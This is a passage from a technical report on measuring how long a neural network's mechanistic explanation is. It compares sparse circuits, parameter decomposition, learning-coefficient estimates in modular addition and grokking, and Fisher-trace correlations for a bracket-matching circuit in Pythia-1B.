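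Hilton says that ARC's existing algorithms scale poorly with depth, and ARC has started a public contest on deep networks. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of width 256. The second uses 16 layers of width 1,024, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, so the ratio of depth to width, L/n, is eight times smaller. The best entries in a warm-up round fed ARC's cumulant estimates into trained networks, which can improve an estimate without giving a better explanation.

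The random networks show that a long description of the weights doesn't imply a long explanation. A network of width 256 with four hidden layers has 327,680 weights. Writing them down at ten bits each takes about 3.3 million bits, unless the random seed is available. But we can explain the average output by saying that the weights are independent Gaussian draws with variance 2/n and giving the general algorithm. A full table of third-order cumulants for 256 neurons has 16.8 million entries, but the algorithm calculates them all from the weights, so they add to the computation without making the explanation longer.

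These networks are deep and nonlinear, so neither property makes a long explanation inevitable, but the networks also do nothing useful. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, specific higher-order cumulants can become much more important in a trained network, and an explanation would have to identify them. The explanation might do this by describing the typical set that the trained weights belong to, as in the proposal mentioned earlier, but ARC doesn't think this works as stated. If a network began by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse, the explanation might have to describe the scrambled weights instead of the original ones.

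In a small experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using their estimates in place of sampled inputs. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because its accuracy is guaranteed only for random weights, and training makes the weights non-random.

### Training for smaller circuits

Researchers can train networks to be easier to explain, instead of explaining whatever ordinary training produces. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task with every component outside it held at its average activation. The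 sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same training loss.

One circuit determines whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. It has 12 components and nine connections. Two neurons detect the opening mark and its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. The circuit's four main parts have a total of 41 connections to the network.

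Another circuit tracks nested lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. This explanation predicts that a very long list will dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Gao and colleagues confirmed the prediction in the full sparse model and found that ordinary models of similar ability make the same mistake. This explanation is less tidy than the first, because the six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts the researchers left out have another 1,217.

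Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its training loss, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Adding parameters while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the model more capable and shrinks its circuits, so the explanation of a task can get shorter. But the description of the weights gets longer, because the position of each nonzero weight takes about 3.3 more bits to record in a network ten times larger.

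The circuits cover selected tasks, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models remain uninterpreted. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights across the whole range of training text. They removed one weight at a time and asked a language model to write a short rule describing where the removal changed the predictions. A rule passed only if restoring the weight where the rule applied undid at least 75 percent of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25 percent. The rule also had to work on new text.

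| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable short rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Second sparse model, trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model with the same architecture as the second | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Sparsity clearly helps, but at least 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have no reliable rule. Some of these failures may come from the language model that wrote the rules, or from looking at weights one at a time. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

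Gao and colleagues suggest that their method would produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models. They also think such models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. That would be a real barrier, but their experiments on small models and simple tasks can't test this possibility.

### Splitting existing weights into simpler parts

Parameter decomposition looks for the shortest mechanistic description of a trained network. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes a version that splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. The decomposition is trained so that each input needs as few of these parts as possible. Training also searches for combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts whose removal would change the network's behaviour, which makes parts with a hidden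 role harder to overlook.

In a language model with 67 million parameters, the method found about 10,000 parts across 24 matrices. Many were active in recognizable contexts. One responded to the eyes of emoticons, and the researchers edited it to make the model complete every emoticon with a shocked face. The edit's side effects were about as small as those of fine-tuning, though fine-tuning performed better. For the sentence "the princess lost her crown", the researchers traced how a signal for "female" travels from "princess" to the prediction of "her".

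These results are evidence against the view that the weights of an ordinary nonlinear network are too entangled to separate, but they don't yet show that the network as a whole has a short explanation. A rank-one part of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix takes about 2,000 numbers to describe, so 10,000 parts of that size would take 20 million. The description gets shorter mainly because each prediction uses only some of the parts. The interactions between parts also need explaining, and Goodfire calls its graphs of them a rough approximation.

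## Which measures follow the size of an explanation?

Most of the measures in this report are much easier to obtain than an explanation. If one of them rose and fell with the size of the shortest adequate explanation, we could use it to tell how hard a network would be to explain before trying. The length of a description of the weights doesn't follow explanation size in general, because the weights of wide random networks need a long description even though the networks' average output has a short explanation. To test the other measures, we need networks whose mechanisms researchers know from independent evidence.

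### Modular addition

The usual test case is a small network that adds modulo p using angles at a few frequencies. To count the frequencies that matter, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) ranks them by the strength of the first-layer weights, keeps only the top few and measures the remaining accuracy. At p = 31, where 15 frequencies are available, one of the two networks it compares depended on more of them than the other. The task therefore doesn't fix the number of frequencies, so we can test whether a measure changes with that number.

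Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, estimated the learning coefficient λ of networks that had learned addition modulo p. They also trained networks of the same design on a random operation with no pattern except that swapping the two inputs doesn't change the result. The estimate was close to 8p for addition. For the random operation it grew like p², and up to p = 25 it matched the number of training examples, 0.8p², apart from a constant offset. At p = 25, 8p is 200 and 0.8p² is 500.

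We would expect this order from the sizes of the explanations. At p = 53, a full table of a random operation has 1,431 distinct answers and takes about 8,200 bits. Explaining an addition network requires the general rule and a list of the network's frequencies, and naming four of the 26 available frequencies takes 14 bits.

The growth with p is harder to interpret, because λ grows in proportion to p while the list of frequencies hardly gets longer. But the list is not a complete explanation by ARC's standard, because it doesn't account for why these particular weights carry out the rule. Each of the p numbers has its own weights, which must put it at the right angle, so the surprise should also grow roughly in proportion to p. Panickssery and Vaintrob calculate a minimum of 4p for one frequency, probably because each frequency uses two coordinates for each possible input and two for each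 possible answer. By ARC's standard, λ therefore grows at about the right rate, although nobody has done the surprise accounting for such a network.

The estimate did not follow the number of frequencies. At p = 53, training runs produced networks with four to seven frequencies, but their estimates were all within about 10 percent of one another. Panickssery and Vaintrob suggest that each frequency can give the right answers on its own. The good solutions would then form several sets that cross, as in the loss u²v², where λ is the same at the crossing as on either axis. They admit this picture is too simple, because several frequencies together achieve a lower loss than it predicts. They also expect the result to hold only for a middle range of weight decay. An explanation of the trained network has to mention every frequency it uses, so λ does not measure a real difference between explanations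 here, although the difference is small in bits.

### Grokking

Grokking allows a comparison within one network, before and after it switches from memorizing to using a general rule. If λ follows the size of the explanation, it should fall at the switch.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 1,024 squaring neurons on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. The estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on unseen pairs climbed sharply. The trace of the Hessian rose and fell with λ until the switch to generalising was complete, then rose again although the networks' answers had stopped changing. The estimated λ instead kept falling to a plateau. This favours λ over the trace as a measure of the mechanism.

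Weight decay may cause the late fall. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes grokking as a three-stage process in which weight decay removes frequencies that are not part of the solution. Removing them would also shorten the explanation.

Other results are less clear. A reader of Panickssery and Vaintrob's post noted that their estimate rises more steeply around the time the network starts to generalize, and that the falling training loss could explain this. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, of which 168 grokked. The change in free energy, which combines the loss and λ, was only weakly related to how long a network took to grok. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) found the same Fourier mechanism in networks that learned steadily, so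 networks can find it without a delayed switch.

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for λ in networks with one layer of K squaring neurons. For a typical solution that has learned its own features,

λ = ½K(3p − 1),

provided K is not too large. For a memorizing solution, they treat the first layer as frozen at its random starting values and find that λ lies between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK. With p = 53 and K = 200, the generalizing solution has λ = 15,800 and the memorizing one has at most 5,300. This is the opposite of what their account of grokking requires. The comparison isn't a fair one, because freezing the first layer removes two thirds of the parameters, but it means that the formulas don't show that generalizing solutions have the lower λ.

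The first formula also reflects almost none of the simplicity of the Fourier mechanism. It gives an effective number of parameters of 31,600 out of 31,800, a reduction of one per neuron. Cullen and colleagues note that λ would be lower if the trained network had only K′ distinct neurons, with K′ replacing K. For λ to fall below 5,300, the network could have no more than 67 distinct neurons out of 200. The formula can't hold for their 1,024-neuron networks, because it gives 161,792 constrained directions, but all 2,809 possible examples, with 53 outputs each, impose only 148,877 constraints.

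Width is a clearer problem, because in their experiments the final estimate of λ grew in proportion to the number of neurons, even though networks of every width learned to generalize. The explanation of a ReLU layer as an integral doesn't get longer when the layer gets wider. In a different architecture, Panickssery and Vaintrob saw the estimate increase only slightly with network size. So λ can distinguish a table from a rule, but in some networks it also grows with the number of neurons, even when an explanation could treat them together.

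Lakkapragada's other experiments show how easily the size of a network can be mistaken for the size of its mechanism. In autoencoders, which squeeze data through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it, the estimate of λ grew linearly with the dimension of the data (R² = 0.998). But the narrow layer was as wide as the data's dimension, so the parameter count grew linearly too. In a footnote, Lakkapragada reports that a wide ReLU network that memorized a sine-wave task had a lower λ than a linear model built from the right waves. However, the two models had different architectures, and λ has no fixed meaning across architectures.

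### Programs with errors

A program's code specifies its mechanism exactly, so programs are a cleaner setting than networks. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) study Turing machines, which are simple idealized computers. A universal machine runs each program by reading its code from a tape, and they let the machine misread each entry with some probability. These probabilities can vary continuously, so every program becomes a point in a parameter space and has its own λ.

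For entry i of the code, let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways in which one misreading of that entry makes the output wrong on input x. Murfet and Troiani replace the loss with a polynomial H that has the same local geometry, and prove that

½·∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = E[gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x)].

If errors in reading two entries change the output on the same inputs and in the same proportions, the two entries count as one direction in the Hessian. The Hessian's rank is the number of entries that affect the output independently.

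Two programs that compute the same function can have different geometry, so λ can depend on the mechanism, as the size of an explanation does. This is a point in favour of λ. But Murfet and Troiani also show that error correction makes many low-order terms vanish, which lowers the upper bound on λ. Suppose a program depends on one entry, which the machine misreads with probability w. The output is then wrong with probability w, so H grows like w² and λ is ½. If the program instead reads the entry three times and takes a majority vote, an error requires at least two misreadings, so H grows like w⁴ and λ is ¼. The second program has a lower λ even though it has more machinery to explain.

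Murfet and Troiani use three worked examples to support their claim that the geometry reflects a program's internal structure. There is no general definition of that structure to test the claim against.

### Does a low λ mean a simple function?

Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* argues that nothing in the theory connects a low λ with a simple function. The connection depends on how parameters map to functions, and the theory's theorems hold for almost any such map. The post's example is a model with 15 parameters:

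f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

Skalse argues that x⁴ has a lower λ than simpler functions that fit the same data point, because more parameter changes leave it unchanged. A Bayesian learner would then prefer x⁴, the more complicated function.

This example doesn't work as stated. With the single data point that Skalse uses, λ is ½ for every function that fits it. With enough data to determine the polynomial, each of the five coefficients contributes ½, so λ is 5/2 whichever polynomial is correct. The multiplicity m, however, is 11 for a constant function and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favours the constant.

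The general claim is still right, as the one-parameter model f(x) = (1 − u²)x⁴ shows. If the true function is x⁴, the best parameter is u = 0, where the loss rises like u⁴ and λ is ¼. If the true function is zero, the best parameters are u = 1 and u = −1, where the loss rises quadratically and λ is ½, so the simpler function has the higher λ.

In the discussion below the post, Daniel Murfet replies that λ measures how much more information is needed to make a nearly correct parameter more precise within a particular model, and that it was never meant to measure the complexity of a function by itself. Murfet thinks singular learning theory is close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalize at all, but far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Skalse agrees that this accurately states the criticism.

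Another reply calls the polynomial example pathological and says λ should correlate reasonably well with simplicity in practice. Skalse agrees that the two are almost certainly correlated in neural networks. The remaining disagreement is about what the theory contributes if the correlation has to be assumed. Skalse prefers to study the map from parameters to functions directly, arguing that random parameters produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones. A third reply points out that this is close to the idea behind λ, since both measure how much of parameter space produces a given behaviour.

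An explanation describes how a particular network works, so a measure of its size should not depend only on the function the network computes. But a measure that depends on the parameterization can also change for reasons unrelated to the mechanism. We therefore need experiments to determine whether λ follows the size of explanations in real networks.

### A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

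Ji and colleagues were the first to make this kind of comparison in a pretrained language model. They gave Pythia-1B strings of nested brackets of four types, up to 16 levels deep, and scored its predictions wherever the next token was a closing bracket. The fully trained model was right 59.5 percent of the time. In most of its errors it predicted an opening bracket, which was usually also legal.

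They identified the circuit by intervening on the model, without using any geometry. They switched off components one at a time, then restored components until they had recovered 80 percent of the correct bracket's lead over a wrong one. Through further tests, they assigned roles to 26 of the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLPs). Some encode the brackets, some track which are still open, some look up which type must close next, and the rest turn this into a prediction.

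To check these roles, Ji and colleagues removed the 24 dimensions that represent the open brackets. Accuracy fell from 61.4 to 14.8 percent, whereas removing 24 random dimensions left it between 58.4 and 62.6 percent. This is strong evidence for the circuit. The account is incomplete, since its four sets of dimensions preserve only 76 percent of the correct bracket's lead.

The team then measured every component at all 154 training checkpoints. A component's causal effect is how far the model's predictions move, in KL divergence, when that component's output is set to zero. They compared this with the trace of the component's Fisher matrix, which is the sum of all the curvatures, and with a soft count of constrained directions at τr² = 10⁶. The table gives median rank correlations between changes from one checkpoint to the next, after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of the weights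 and the training step.

| | Fisher trace | Direction count |
|---|---|---|
| All 144 components | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| The 26 circuit components | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| The other 118 components | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Each component against the model-wide median effect | 0.50 | 0.13 |

The last row weakens the case for the trace as the better measure. A component's trace correlates almost as well with the typical causal effect in the whole model as with the component's own effect, so most of the 0.51 correlation comes from a trend that all components share. When each trace is paired with the causal effect of another component chosen at random, the correlation is 0.26.

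The direction count is more specific to each component, but it fails for the circuit. Ji and colleagues infer that circuit components become more important by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrain. This growth increases the trace but not the count. The count also has no natural cut-off, because there is no gap in the curvatures.

A third quantity, which measures how sharply the predictions respond when a component's output is scaled slightly up or down, did much better. Its changes had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in causal effect. Once this quantity was taken into account, the trace had almost no relation to causal effect (0.07). But scaling an output slightly is a small version of switching it off, so we learn little about geometry from this agreement.

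At the last checkpoint, an estimate of λ for each component had a rank correlation of 0.64 with causal effect. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. The natural sample had 177 scored positions, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic one, and the researchers had not identified a circuit for the natural text. Even the 0.64 isn't evidence for counting directions, because at the settings used, the estimate ranked components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a correlation of 0.997.

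The correlations also depended on the units used for the weight changes. These draws moved each weight in proportion to the typical size of the weights in its matrix. When Ji and colleagues moved all weights by the same absolute amount, the correlations rose to 0.86 on synthetic brackets and 0.56 on natural text. This also changed the overall size of the movements, but a comparison that depends this much on the choice of units can't show which components the data constrain most.

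Measuring components one at a time can also miss a job that several of them share, which an explanation would have to describe. The eight heads in the first layer can largely replace one another, so switching off all eight does far more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The sum of their traces followed the sum of their separate effects (0.71) but not their joint effect (0.03).

The experiments also cast doubt on earlier estimates of λ for models of this size. Under standard settings, SGLD moved the weights by about three to seven times their typical size, and none of the 48 chains at any standard setting ended at weights that preserved the model's predictions. In a whole-model run with the settings from the team's own larger sweep, the average loss rose from 1.4 to 10.6 nats, close to the 10.8 of random guessing. When the penalty was strong enough to keep the chains nearby, with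 γ around 700,000, the loss no longer affected where they went. Such estimates describe how a model breaks under large disturbances, which may still be informative, but they don't measure the local volume that defines λ.

### Causal importance and explanation length

Even a perfect correlation in this study would not have shown that geometry follows the size of an explanation, because causal effect measures how important a component is, not how long its explanation must be. A head that copies the type of the last open bracket might be essential to the task and take one sentence to explain, while a component with a small effect might handle dozens of unrelated exceptions and need a much longer explanation.

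Ji and colleagues give a simple example in which importance varies while dimension stays the same. Suppose a model predicts a number with mean sθ and variance 1, and the trained value of θ is 1. Then λ is ½ for every nonzero s, but setting θ to zero changes the predictions by s²/2 nats. This effect is 0.5 nats when s = 1 and 50 nats when s = 10, although the explanation is "multiply by s" in both cases.

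The bracket study tests the question only indirectly, because it compares components within one model and doesn't measure the length of each component's explanation. The modular addition experiments test it more directly, because the mechanism has parts that we can count, but they cover small networks and one very regular task.

The table below compares the measures. The last two rows are direct measures of an explanation, which the others would have to predict.

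| Measure | What it counts | What it ignores | Cost | Evidence linking it to explanation size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Weights and biases | All redundancy | None | Wide random networks are a counterexample |
| Functional dimension | Independent ways to change the function | The data distribution and the tolerance | Rank of a large matrix, so small networks only | No direct test |
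| Hessian rank | Directions with any curvature | Steepness and higher-order effects | Full spectrum, so small networks only | No direct test in trained networks |
| Well-determined parameter count | Directions that are steep on a chosen scale | Directions below that scale | Approximate spectrum, feasible for large models | Does not follow the growth of the bracket circuit (0.09) |
| Hessian or Fisher trace | Total curvature | The number of directions | A few dozen curvature measurements | Follows causal effect (0.51), mostly as a shared trend; rises after grokking |
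| Effective degrees of freedom | Response of the predictions to the training labels | Structure learned without labels | At least one extra training run | No direct test |
| Learning coefficient | How fast the low-loss volume shrinks | Constant factors, such as the bits for signs | Hundreds to thousands of sampling steps, with results that are hard to check | Separates tables from rules, but misses the number of frequencies and can grow with width |
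| Prequential code length | Bits needed to send the labels during learning | The mechanism, and most behaviour on rare inputs | One or more training runs | No direct test |
| Compressibility | Bits in the smallest working version found | Patterns that the method cannot use | Low for rounding, higher with retraining | Rounding weights does not make a network easier to understand |
| Compact proof | Work needed to guarantee an accuracy | Errors that cancel by chance | Detailed analysis by hand | Direct, but the worst case can make it too long |
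| Surprise accounting | Coincidences in the explanation, plus what it leaves unexplained | Anything the reference class takes for granted | Detailed analysis by hand | Direct, with a full count for a ten-weight network |
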